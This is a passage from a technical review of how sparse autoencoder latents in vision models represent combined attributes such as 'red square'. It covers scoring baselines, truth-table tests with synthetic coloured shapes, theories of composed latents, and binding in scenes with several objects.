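La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) wanted to avoid depending on labelled datasets, so in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* they replaced the human labels with masks from CAT-Seg, a segmentation model that marks whatever concepts the user lists. A researcher can then analyse a bird classifier with words for species, colours and body parts. In a survey of 100 people, the formulas for such a classifier scored 4.30 out of 5 for relevance. Formulas based on ADE20K's human labels scored 1.51, and some of them described the classifier's neurons with terms such as "pool table".

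Changing the source of the labels also changes the formulas. On ADE20K, where both kinds of mask are available, the two methods shared only 56 per cent of their labels for the neurons' highest activations. Some disagreements were between near-synonyms, such as "CD player" and "video player". Others were mistakes, as when the segmentation model labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

La Rosa and Gilpin did not run either version of the search on SAE latents. The optimal search covers only convolutional networks and leaves transformers to future work. The open-vocabulary paper excludes SAEs from its comparison because they serve different goals and were not designed to match the location of concepts. The search could in principle be applied to SAE latents, since an SAE trained on patches gives each latent an activation map. However, Mencattini and colleagues found holes in those maps,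 which would lower a pixel-level IoU even for a latent that responds to the right objects.

### How a high score can mislead

Suppose we have 1,000 images, each showing one shape. 20 per cent of the shapes are red and 25 per cent are squares, and the two attributes are independent. The images then show 50 red squares, 150 other red shapes, 200 other squares and 600 shapes that are neither red nor square.

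A latent that fires on every image carries no information, but it can still have a high F1 score. In a set of 1,000 images where the formula "not (red and square)" is true of 950, the latent's F1 for that formula is 2 × 950 / (1,000 + 950) = 0.97.

A latent that fires on all squares and nothing else ignores colour. Its F1 is 2 × 250 / (250 + 400) = 0.77 for "red or square" and 2 × 50 / (250 + 50) = 0.33 for "red and square". Even the lower score corresponds to an IoU of 0.2, twice the mean that Mu and Andreas reached with ten-concept formulas.

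In their open-vocabulary study, La Rosa and Gilpin divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and searched for a formula for each range. For the scene classifier, formulas for the lowest range had the best average IoU, about 0.21, compared with 0.08 for the highest range. But the formulas for the lowest ranges were often uninformative defaults based on very common concepts, such as "building" or "person".

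### Baselines and corrections

One safeguard is to calculate the F1 score that a latent would get for a formula if it ignored the image. If the formula is true of a share p of the images, a latent that always fires gets 2p / (1 + p), which is 0.97 for "not (red and square)", 0.57 for "red or square" and 0.10 for "red and square". A latent that fires on a random share q of the images gets about 2pq / (p + q), which is 0.31 for "red or square" if it fires as often as the "square" latent.

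Another option is to use a score that already allows for chance, such as correlation, which is one of the five scores that passed the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues. Its average is zero for a latent that fires at random. A formula and its negation have correlations of the same size with opposite signs, so a NOT formula doesn't score higher just because it is true of most images.

Neither correction catches the "square" latent, though. The table compares it with a latent that does follow "red or square" but misses a random 40 per cent of cases.

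| Latent | Fires on red squares | Fires on other red shapes | Fires on other squares | Fires on the rest | F1 for "red or square" | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fires | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.57 | undefined |
| Square only | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Red or square, with misses | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The "square" latent scores better on both measures, although it doesn't follow the formula "square or red". Firing rates on red shapes that aren't square distinguish the two latents, because the "square" latent never fires on those shapes. Scoring each part of the formula separately also helps. The "square" latent has an F1 of 1 for "square" alone, so adding "or red" makes the description worse.

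A penalty on formula length applies the same idea to a whole search. Without one, a search can keep adding concepts to cover whatever the formula has missed. For neuron 106, the IoU was 0.05 with one concept, 0.12 with three and 0.17 with ten. If each additional concept subtracts 0.01, the scores become 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08, and the three-concept formula scores highest. The size of the penalty is a judgement call, so it should be fixed before the search.

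Choosing the best of billions of formulas also favours those that fit quirks of the dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using one set of images to find a description and another to score it. But a fresh sample of photographs usually has the same gaps as the first. If neither set contains a ball pit in a dining room, both formulas for that neuron still score the same. According to *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), even LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images, contains few or no examples of many plausible pairings of an attribute and an object. The second set should therefore include combinations missing from the first.

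Finally, researchers should repeat the whole procedure on an SAE whose weights are partly or wholly random, because with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match an attribute by luck. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs whose encoder or decoder was set at random and kept fixed during training. On language-model benchmarks, these SAEs scored close to fully trained ones, and the gap was only 3 to 8 per cent when a classifier could use five latents at once. A good score for several latents together may therefore depend little on what the SAE learned. Vision SAEs may behave differently, and this comparison would show whether they do.

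### How far to trust the names of latents

Many analyses skip these checks and rely on the names of latents, which works only if a name predicts when its latent fires. For example, they assume that the overlap between a "red" latent and a "square" latent must be "red square".

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, measured how well written explanations predict the activations of vision SAE latents. They trained three kinds of SAE on patch activations from DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, using three image datasets. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had a captioning model describe every square. A language model then read the captions and activations for five of a latent's top images and described what the latent responds to. The language model used only this explanation and the captions of ten other images,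 five top images and five random ones, to predict the latent's activation in each square. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

The mean correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset. It was 0.02 to 0.16 for Top-K SAEs, 0.15 to 0.35 for ReLU SAEs, and 0.28 to 0.43 for matching pursuit SAEs, which select latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. Even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 19 per cent of the variation in a latent's activation.

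When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions for one of the SAEs, the mean correlation fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the names were not arbitrary. Some latents were easy to describe. The language model scored 0.66 on one that responded to branches and 0.88 on one that responded to water, and 16 human participants averaged 0.51 and 0.63.

Low scores are partly due to the captions, which leave out much of what is in an image. The explanations also tended to use generic words, which makes precise prediction harder. However, half of the test images were chosen because they activated the latent strongly. This kind of sampling failed the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, so some explanations may have scored too high. The ReLU SAEs were unusually dense, with about half of their latents active at once, so the scores may not apply to sparser SAEs.

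An SAE could do well on another measure of interpretability and still have names that predict little. Chiaburu and colleagues compared their score with several measures of the dictionary's structure and with the Monosemanticity Score, which Pach and colleagues use to measure how similar a latent's images are. The two interpretability scores did not correlate strongly with each other or with any of the structural measures.

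*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests a neuron's description by giving it to an image generator and comparing the neuron's activations on the generated images with its activations on ordinary control images. One of its scores, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen generated image activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen control image. For output neurons of a ResNet-18, whose correct labels are known, the average AUC was 0.98 for the correct label and 0.47 for a random one.

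This test can fail to distinguish a latent for a compound concept from a latent for one of its parts. Generated pictures of red squares would activate a "red" latent just as well as a "red square" latent, so both will have an AUC close to 1 unless the control images contain many red circles and blue squares. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that AUC on its own is unreliable. To tell the two latents apart, we need images for every row of the truth table.

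### A direct test with coloured shapes

Simple computer-generated images make this possible because a researcher can produce every combination in equal numbers. *Complexity Induction* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses circles, rectangles and triangles in red, blue, green and yellow. Position, size, rotation and shade vary at random, and every image has added noise. Two of the twelve combinations of shape and colour, such as red circles and yellow triangles, appear only in the final test. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) uses a similar set of three shapes and six colours to test vision encoders.

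Applied to a vision SAE, with squares in place of rectangles, the test could go like this:

1. Generate images of all twelve combinations and record which latents fire on each image.
2. Set aside four combinations: red squares, yellow squares, blue circles and green triangles. Every colour and every shape still appears in at least two of the remaining eight.
3. Use those eight to choose a "red" latent and a "square" latent and to set their thresholds.
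4. Check the formulas on the four combinations set aside. Both latents should fire on red squares, only "square" on yellow squares, and neither on blue circles or green triangles.
5. Repeat with red circles set aside in place of red squares, to cover the row "red but not square".
6. Change one attribute of an image at a time, keeping everything else the same, and check that only the matching latent switches.

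In the second step, the researcher sets aside as many combinations as possible while leaving two for each value to fit on. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* proves that two combinations per value are enough for perfect generalisation to the rest if the model represents an image as a sum of separate parts, one for each attribute. Real models only approximate this, so the researcher should also try fitting on more combinations.

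Firing rates should be reported separately for each combination, because equal numbers of images don't remove the base-rate problem. In the full grid, "not (red and square)" is true of eleven combinations out of twelve, so a latent that always fires would have an F1 of 0.96.

Testing storage requires a different split, because nobody can find a "red square" latent without looking at red squares. The researcher can choose the latent using red squares and some of the other combinations, then test it on red squares of new sizes and shades and on the combinations not yet used. The latent should fire on the new red squares but not on the other combinations.

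The last step is to change one attribute at a time, because AND, OR and NOT predict different responses. Changing a red square to blue should switch off a latent for "red and square", leave one for "red or square" on, and switch on one for "not red". Then changing the blue square to a blue circle should switch off the "red or square" latent. Klotz and colleagues point out that testing vision SAEs often requires images that isolate one attribute like this, and their edited bird photographs are a partial version of this step.

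Even if the two chosen latents behave as predicted, the code as a whole is not compositional if changing the colour also switches dozens of latents unrelated to colour. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) examined this in SAEs for language models. In a toy model with synthetic inputs, the set of active latents behaved like a collection of independent parts. With controlled changes to natural text, how much the set changed did not match how much the meaning changed for people.

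A failure on coloured shapes would be weaker evidence than a success, because an SAE trained on photographs might have no good latent for a flat red square, even if it represents red cars and square windows well. A success would still need to be repeated on photographs.

### The closest existing studies

No published study appears to have run this whole test on a vision SAE. In the closest vision study, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) used linear classifiers instead of SAE latents. They fitted the classifiers on some combinations of concepts and tested them on the rest, using embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP and DINO.

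They also proved that perfect generalisation to unseen combinations requires a particular structure when attributes have two values and training is standard. If every combination is recognisable, classifiers fitted on a permitted subset work on all combinations, and fitting on a different permitted subset gives the same probabilities, then each embedding must be a sum of one part per attribute, with the directions for different attributes at right angles. The real models had this structure only in part, and those with more of it did better on unseen combinations. This is encouraging for read-out with AND, since "red" and "square" would then add up in the same way whatever they appear with, although an SAE would still have to find those directions without labels.

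*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) used SAEs on a model that processes images, in a study of construction-site safety. It trained Top-K SAEs on several layers, including one in the vision encoder. It then ranked latents by how well they detected a worker, an excavator, the relation between the two, or a hazard, and evaluated them on held-out data. This separates choosing latents from testing them, as a truth-table test should. However, the study ranked latents by AUC and matched individual latents to individual labels, so it did not check a formula over two latents row by row.

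The most direct evidence on how SAEs handle new combinations of concepts comes from synthetic data. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generated activation vectors by adding up known concept directions, with only a few concepts present in each vector. They withheld some combinations from the SAE's training data, which is stricter than withholding them only when choosing latents. For example, the SAE might see the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. The SAEs often failed to recover which concepts were present in the new combinations.

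One possible cause was the encoder, which computes the whole code in a single pass and may be tuned to familiar combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore replaced it with an algorithm that finds the best sparse code for each input separately. The algorithm did not close the gap when it used the SAE's own decoder directions, but it recovered the concepts almost perfectly when it used the true directions. This means the information was present, and the SAE had learned the wrong directions.

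Part of this check still works in a vision model, where nobody knows the true directions. If the SAE's "red" and "square" latents fail on unseen red squares but linear classifiers fitted on the same eight combinations succeed, the vision model represents the combination in a usable form and the SAE has failed to capture it. If the classifiers also fail, the problem may be in the vision model.

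## When an SAE learns "red square" instead of "red" and "square"

An SAE can represent a red square by activating its "red" and "square" latents together (co-activation) or by activating a single composed "red square" latent. Both codes can reconstruct the same activation vector, so their training loss differs only in the sparsity term, which is lower for the composed latent.

### What each code costs

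Suppose a vision model represents a red square as the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for "red" and one for "square". Two separate latents can reconstruct this sum by each firing with strength 1. A composed "red square" latent has a single unit vector pointing halfway between the two. The sum has length √(1² + 1²) = √2, so the composed latent has to fire with strength √2 to reconstruct it.

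| Code | What fires | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | "red" at 1, "square" at 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Composed latent | "red square" at 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |

Every decoder direction must have length one, because training could otherwise lengthen the directions and lower the activations, which would shrink L1 without changing the reconstruction. The reduction in L1 from composing grows with the number of attributes, since three attributes add 3 to L1 as separate latents but only 1.73 as one composed latent. In a Top-K SAE, a latent that composes two attributes takes up one of the k places instead of two, which leaves a place for something else in the image.

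Composed latents require a larger dictionary. Five colours and three shapes need 5 + 3 = 8 separate latents but 5 × 3 = 15 composed ones. Adding four textures raises these totals to 12 and 60. A fully composed code also has no "red" latent, so reading out "red" requires an OR over "red circle", "red square" and "red triangle".

A composed code also handles unseen pairs poorly. Suppose the training images show every pair except green triangles. Separate "green" and "triangle" latents can still fire together on the first green triangle, but a composed code has no latent for that pair. The SAE can only mix latents for other green shapes and other triangles. This adds unwanted shapes and colours, which the SAE can't subtract because activations can't be negative. If all eight colour and shape directions are at right angles, the best possible mixture uses six latents and still loses 27 per cent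 of the vector's squared length.

Separate latents don't guarantee success on new pairs either. In the synthetic tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, even SAEs trained with full supervision failed on the withheld pair.

### Dictionary size and the frequency of pairs

An SAE can mix the two codes by keeping "red" and "square" and adding "red square" as a ninth latent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what other latent could be added instead. Under the loss from the first section with λ = 0.1, adding "red square" lowers the loss by about 0.06 on every image of a red square. Adding an attribute that the dictionary lacks, such as "striped", lowers it by about 0.90 on every striped image. Red squares would have to be about 16 times as common as stripes for "red square" to be the better choice.

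An SAE with a small dictionary should therefore tend to learn separate latents. As the dictionary grows, the attributes that still lack a latent become rarer, and composed latents for common pairs start to be worth learning. We might expect a latent for "yellow banana" to appear before one for "purple banana".

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in language models. It compared SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some latents added information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others had directions close to that of a latent already in the smaller SAE, and some of these were close to several at once, as a "red square" latent would be to "red" and "square".

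For GPT-2, "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where identical directions score 1 and perpendicular directions score 0. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.71 to each, just above the threshold. An equal mixture of three has a similarity of 0.58 to each and would count as new information, so this method could miss composed latents with more than two parts.

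### Composed latents in a toy model

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the sparsity argument in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They started from a thought experiment with five colours and three shapes, but their data were lists of four numbers, not images. We can call the first pair of numbers red and blue, and the second pair square and circle. In each list, exactly one number from each pair was above zero, and the four possible combinations were equally common.

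A small network learned to compress these four numbers into two and then recover them. It placed red and blue at opposite ends of one axis, and square and circle at opposite ends of another. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the compressed vectors. Because they knew the true features, they could check whether the SAE's directions lay along the axes (separate latents) or along the diagonals between them (composed latents).

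In the first version, the two numbers in a pair were always equal. All five SAEs trained at the main setting learned composed latents, and only one also found a true feature. In the second version, the two numbers varied independently, and the SAEs learned the composed pairs even more cleanly. A few runs found separate latents when the learning rate was high and the sparsity penalty low, but other runs at the same settings reached a lower loss with composed latents.

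In a third version, 75 per cent of inputs contained only one feature, such as red without any shape. More SAEs found the true features, but many still did not. Changing the learning rate or the penalty did not reliably help.

The L1 penalty explains the first result better than the third. If the two numbers are a and b, the L1 in this model is a + b for separate latents and √2 times the larger number for composed latents. Composing lowers L1 by 29 per cent when the numbers are equal, but by only 6 per cent on average when they vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1. For a single feature, composing raises L1 by 41 per cent because two diagonal latents have to fire. When the numbers vary independently, composed latents therefore have the lower L1 only if pairs make up more than 78 per cent of inputs. At 25 per cent, separate latents should have the lower L1, so the composed ones that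 remained probably came from training runs that had settled on a poor solution.

Anders and colleagues also tried penalising similarity between decoder directions, which did not help. In two dimensions, the four diagonals are as far apart as the four axes, so the penalty doesn't favour the axes. In some runs, the penalty made two directions collapse into one.

The model's small size limits what we can conclude from this experiment. With two colours and two shapes, an SAE needs four latents whether it learns the colours and shapes separately or learns each pair, so learning pairs doesn't require a larger dictionary. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the true features once there were many more possible pairs than features.

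### When separate latents are optimal

Two theories from 2026 address larger dictionaries, and at first sight they give opposite answers.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a test that the latents of any optimal dictionary must pass, assuming an L1 penalty and an ideal encoder. For two latents, measure the second latent's activation as a distance from its average, scaled so that silence counts as −1. Call this s, and call the angle between the two directions θ. The condition is

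smallest s while the first latent is off ≤ −cos θ ≤ largest s while the first latent is off

The same condition must hold with the two latents swapped. At right angles, −cos θ is 0, so "square" must be above its average on some images without red and below it on others. A dataset with blue squares and blue circles meets this condition. If it also has red circles, it meets the swapped condition too.

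If every square in the data is red, the "square" latent never fires without "red". Then s is always −1, and the condition holds only if the two directions are identical, so "red" and "square" can't be two stable latents. Training can lower the loss by replacing them with two latents that never fire together, such as "red square" and "red but not square".

Passing the test means that small changes to the existing latents don't help, but a dictionary with more latents could still do better. Dorrell also shows that no extra latent can lower the loss once the reconstruction error on every input is at most λ/2, using λ as in the first section. The L1 penalty makes each active latent fire too weakly by λ/2. For a red square, two perpendicular latents together leave an error of 0.71λ, which exceeds this limit, while a composed latent leaves exactly λ/2, which meets it. With enough latents, the optimal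 dictionary has one for every direction in which the data lie, including one for every pair that occurs.

Dorrell checked the first condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French, German or computer code instead of the English web text it was trained on. For instance, a latent for French loan words fired on so much French text that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. An SAE trained on photographs might fail in the same way on computer-generated coloured shapes, and checking the condition would be an easy way to find out.

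Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, expect larger dictionaries to contain more latents for separate features. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, called atoms, with at most K present in any input. They prove that a good enough SAE with fewer latents than there are atoms still recovers the most common atoms, and recovers more atoms as it grows. It is certain to recover any atom that is sufficiently common compared with all the atoms that don't fit in the dictionary.

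The proof requires every atom to appear often enough without any given other atom. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A very small vocabulary might include the word "sidewalktree", but describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for "sidewalk" and "tree" are just as concise and cover more situations.

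Dorrell's loss penalises all activation, so a composed latent always reduces the penalty, whereas Peng and colleagues let each input use up to K latents, with no benefit from using fewer. If every image shows one colour and one shape, a Top-K SAE with k = 2 can represent all fifteen pairs perfectly with eight latents. With k = 1, it needs fifteen. The sparsity setting can therefore matter as much as the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues used SAEs with a sparsity penalty for GPT-2, which fits this explanation.

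Peng and colleagues tested their theory on embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts) from two language models. They trained Top-K SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70 per cent of the latent directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. Other latents went through a stage, as SAE size increased, in which they combined concepts. In the smallest SAE for one model, a latent for words beginning with "a" fired on 96 per cent of examples beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, the figure fell to 24 per cent because a latent that mixed "a" with "ab" fired instead. With 131,072 latents, it rose back to 95 per cent, and "ab" had its own latent.

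The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs a higher k, which is good evidence that too strict a sparsity limit produces composed latents. But this evidence concerns a general feature and its special cases, not two attributes that can combine freely, like colour and shape. Peng and colleagues also treated the largest SAE's latents as the atoms when they decomposed the latents of smaller SAEs. If some of the largest SAE's latents were themselves composed, this analysis would not reveal it.

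The SAEs were trained and tested mainly on text, but one of the embedding models also accepts images. Some colour latents responded to the same colours in written codes, words and pictures.

### Taking composed latents apart

Leask and colleagues developed the meta-SAE to look for composed latents in a trained SAE. It is a second SAE, trained on the first one's decoder directions, that rebuilds each direction from a smaller dictionary. If the first SAE has latents for "red square", "red circle" and "blue square", a meta-SAE can rebuild them from parts such as "red" and "square".

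They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents on the 49,152 directions of an SAE for GPT-2. It broke each direction into four parts on average. The parts of a latent for Albert Einstein included science, famous people, Germany and words that begin with E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.

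The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the latents' decoder directions. Some of the rest may be specific to Einstein and not a combination of other parts. Shared parts also don't prove that the language model builds "Einstein" from them, since related concepts could have similar directions for other reasons.

*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) uses the method to discourage combined latents during training. It trains the two SAEs in alternation and penalises the main SAE for every direction that the meta-SAE can rebuild easily. On GPT-2 large, the penalty reduced the average strength of the correlation between latents' firing by 7.5 per cent. A score for how well the latents can be predicted from written descriptions rose from 0.230 to 0.248 (7.6 per cent), but the squared reconstruction error also rose, by 9.3 per cent. A stronger penalty made both the error and the correlations worse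 than in an ordinary SAE. On Gemma 2 9B, the description score rose by 8.6 per cent, though those SAEs had not finished training.

Weaker correlations are poor evidence that latents have become less composed. In a dataset with five colours and three shapes, all pairs equally common, the average strength of correlation is 0.14 between the eight separate latents and 0.07 between the fifteen composed ones. The composed latents are less correlated because each one is rare. Levinson's examples are more informative. An ordinary latent for the word "too" covered both "too hot" and "me too", and the penalty separated these two meanings. But separating unrelated meanings is different from splitting "red square" into "red" and "square".

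### Changing the structure of the dictionary

Other repairs change how the latents relate to one another. A Matryoshka SAE divides its dictionary into nested groups, each of which has to reconstruct the activations by itself. A group of eight latents can't have a separate latent for each of fifteen colour-shape pairs, so this encourages general latents in the smallest groups and more specific ones among the latents that larger groups add.

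In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) make the hierarchy explicit by assigning each specific latent to a more general parent. The specific latent can fire only when its parent does. They tested this on GPT-2 small with a composition score, which is the average of each latent's highest cosine similarity to any other latent. A lower score suggests that fewer latents share parts. Tree SAEs scored clearly lower than Top-K SAEs. Compared with Matryoshka SAEs, they scored slightly higher at the main dictionary size of about 24,000 latents and lower at about 6,000.

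*C²R* (2026) adds a training term that encourages consistency across inputs. SAEs trained with this term had lower composition scores than ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs, and marginally lower scores than OrtSAE, which directly penalises similar decoder directions. The result held for Gemma-2-2B and a language model with 8 billion parameters.

The composition score would distinguish separate latents from composed ones if five colours and three shapes had directions at right angles to one another. Separate latents would score 0, whereas "red square" and "red circle" would have a similarity of 0.5 because they share "red". In the toy model of Anders and colleagues, though, both kinds of latent score 0. Latents for scarlet and crimson can also raise the score because their directions are similar, even if neither latent is composed. A method that penalises similar directions, such as OrtSAE, will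 tend to lower the score whether or not its latents match the true attributes.

A tree also fits colour and shape badly. "Red square" is a special case of both "red" and "square", but each latent in a Tree SAE has only one parent. If "red" is the parent, the "red square" latent adds what distinguishes red squares from other red things. Squares of other colours then need another latent, which isn't linked to the "red square" latent. Trees suit concepts such as "dog" and "labrador" better.

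These measurements of meta-SAEs, the decomposability penalty and tree-structured SAEs all come from language models. For images, *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced a Matryoshka SAE for CLIP, and *CFM* (2026) trained one with 8,192 latents in six groups on CLIP's image patch vectors. But the composition scores above don't show whether those SAEs have fewer "red square" latents than a Top-K SAE.

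Another option is to choose the attributes in advance. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) assigns latents to chosen concepts before training and learns only the decoder. This made new combinations possible in Stable Diffusion 3.5, but the latents describe the text prompt, not an image. The method also requires knowing which attributes to separate, so it can't show whether an ordinary SAE would find them.

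### Whether latents survive a new attribute

If a code is built from separate latents, the latents that fire for a combination of attributes should be the union of those that fire for each attribute. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak called this the union property and tested it on language models in *Beyond a Bag of Features*.

They first used synthetic vectors made from known directions. For every pair of directions, they recorded which latents fired on each direction alone and which fired on the sum. They then compared the latents that fired on the sum with those expected to fire, using IoU, recall (the share of expected latents that fired) and precision (the share of firing latents that were expected).

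With 10 to 100 directions in a 50-dimensional space, the scores were mostly between 0.8 and 1. When the dictionary was too small, some expected latents did not fire, but few unexpected ones fired. The property also held in a 1,000-dimensional space once the dictionary was large enough. With 5,000 directions, it held even in some SAEs that had fewer latents than directions.

These results differ from those of Anders and colleagues because latents for combinations were much less useful on this data. With 50 possible directions, each present independently in 20 per cent of inputs, an input contained about ten on average. Fifty directions form 1,225 pairs, but the largest dictionary for that space had only 100 latents. In their experiment, four latents were enough to cover every pair.

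Bolik and colleagues then tested real text, using 200 chains that each started with a noun, such as "shovel", and gained as many as five compatible adjectives, such as "yellow". They placed each phrase in the same short sentence and compared the latents that fired on the noun itself. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for the bare noun should keep firing.

Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the latents that fired on the bare noun did not fire in the longer phrase. This share grew with each added adjective and was often larger in later layers. The general pattern was similar for SAEs on Gemma 3, GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B.

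A Top-K SAE lets only k latents fire at once, so new latents have to replace old ones. If k is 32 and "yellow" brings in five new latents, five of the original 32 (16 per cent) stop firing, even if the model represents the shovel exactly as before. This can't explain the main results, which come from Gemma 3 SAEs, where each latent has its own threshold and the number that fire isn't fixed.

Feature absorption, where a more specific latent activates in place of a general one, may explain part of the loss. For example, the "shovel" latent might not activate on a yellow shovel if a "yellow shovel" latent did so instead. But the Gemma SAEs showed much the same pattern as the others, even though their Matryoshka design reduces absorption. Bolik and colleagues also thought that accidental overlap between directions was too weak to explain the whole loss.

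In the smallest Gemma model, up to about 60 per cent of the lost latents in the middle layers had been detectable in earlier layers. At the noun, around 80 per cent of these had scores close to zero before the threshold was applied, so they had faded and the adjective had not pushed them strongly below zero.

This is strong evidence against reading a set of active latents as a plain list of properties. It is weaker evidence for composed latents, since a "shovel" latent can stop firing without a "yellow shovel" latent firing in its place. The language model may also represent the noun differently when it follows the adjective, in which case the SAE's latents would reflect a real change in the model.

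### What an image version would need

The text experiment doesn't transfer directly to images, because a sentence can use the bare noun "shovel" but a picture has to show the shovel in some colour. Even a grey shovel or a line drawing would probably activate latents for its own appearance.

Comparing several pictures would avoid this problem. We could define the "red" set as the latents that fire on red circles and red triangles but not on blue or green ones. The "square" set would be the latents that fire on blue and green squares but not on other blue and green shapes. If the union property holds, both sets should fire on red squares. A latent that fires only on red squares may be a composed latent. If the code were fully composed, both sets would be empty, because no latent would fire on more than one combination.

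The shapes should have the same size and position in every picture, so the comparison covers the same patches. Some latents will change whenever the picture does, so the experiment needs a control, such as a slightly different shade of red. Only losses beyond those in the control would count against the union property. The SAE should let the number of active latents vary, since a fixed k forces some losses. Each picture should contain one object, because several objects would raise the separate problem of which colour belongs to which shape.

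Researchers could also test the explanations by training SAEs of several sizes on datasets in which red squares are either rare or common. With an L1 penalty, composed latents should appear first for common pairs and in larger dictionaries. With a Top-K SAE, raising k should make these latents disappear if Peng and colleagues are right. Running a meta-SAE on each dictionary would show whether the candidate latents have directions made of "red" and "square".

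## Colour and shape in scenes with several objects

In a picture of a single object, "there is something red and something square" means the same as "there is a red square", but this isn't true in a picture of two objects. Suppose one image shows a red square beside a blue circle, and another shows a blue square beside a red circle. Both images contain red, blue, a square and a circle, so if an SAE has a perfect latent for each of these four attributes, all four latents fire on both images. Any formula that combines these latents using AND, OR and NOT therefore gives the same output for both images, and can't distinguish the one that contains the red square.

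The two images differ in whether one object has both attributes. With ∃ for "there is at least one", the two statements are:

Image-level AND: (∃x red(x)) ∧ (∃y square(y))

Object-level AND: ∃x (red(x) ∧ square(x))

Both images satisfy the image-level AND, but only the first satisfies the object-level AND. To get the object-level AND right, a code must represent which attributes belong to the same object, which is called binding.

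The mistake becomes common as the number of shapes per image grows. Suppose again that 20 per cent of shapes are red and 25 per cent are squares, independently. With one shape per image, the image-level AND selects exactly the images with a red square. With more shapes, it still selects every image with a red square, but it also selects some without one. Only 62 per cent of the images it selects contain a red square when there are two shapes per image, and only 44 per cent when there are five.

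The same problem arises within a single animal in photographs. Klotz and colleagues point out that "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" may share one "yellow" latent, with other latents representing the body part. If "black" works the same way, then over the whole image, a bird with a yellow crown and a black throat activates the same latents as one with a black crown and a yellow throat.

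### Three ways to keep attributes together

One solution is a composed latent for "red square". Sparsity favours such latents for common pairs (see the previous section), but they need a larger dictionary. Covering every pair of eight colours and eight shapes takes 64 composed latents, compared with 16 latents if colour and shape are separate.

A composed latent also depends on what the activation vector contains. The AND latent in the section on geometry fires when redness plus squareness exceeds 1.5. If the vision model summarises a scene by adding up its attributes, both of our images have a redness of 1 and a squareness of 1, so this latent fires on both. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, make the same point with a duck and a capybara, since adding their two vectors gives the same sum whichever animal is sitting on the other. A composed latent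 on a summary vector can distinguish such scenes only if the model has already put something besides the sum into that vector.

Another solution is to read the latents patch by patch and let location do the binding. We then look for a single patch on which "red" and "square" both fire. This needs only the 16 separate latents, but it works only if we apply AND before combining the patches:

| Image | Latents on the square's patches | Latents on the circle's patches | Latents pooled over all patches |
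|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | red, square | blue, circle | red, blue, square, circle |
| Blue square, red circle | blue, square | red, circle | red, blue, square, circle |

Pooling combines the patch codes into one code for the image, usually by taking each latent's average or maximum over the patches. Lim and colleagues instead count the patches on which a latent fires. If the square and the circle cover equally many patches and the latents fire equally strongly on both, all three methods give identical results for the two images. A composed "red square" latent that fires on individual patches takes up extra dictionary space, but it preserves the pairing of colour and shape after pooling.

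Even without pooling, patches don't correspond well to objects. One patch can contain parts of two objects. A "square" latent might also fire on the corners of a red square while a "red" latent fires on its interior, so that the two fire on different patches of the same object. Holes in a latent's activation map cause the same mismatch. Attention also moves information between patches, so in a late layer a "red" latent could fire on a blue square because of a red circle next to it.

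The remaining solution is a code that ties each attribute to a particular object. Let x be the sum of the first object's attribute directions and y the sum of the second's. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a model that stores the pair as

r = Ax + By

where A and B are two fixed matrices. If A and B are, for example, random rotations, "red" points in one direction when it belongs to the first object and in a nearly perpendicular direction when it belongs to the second. An SAE trained on such vectors would tend to learn two "red" latents, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. The formula for a red square becomes (red₁ AND square₁) OR (red₂ AND square₂). Eight colours and eight shapes need 16 latents for each object position, so with more than four positions this code takes up more of the dictionary than the 64 composed latents.

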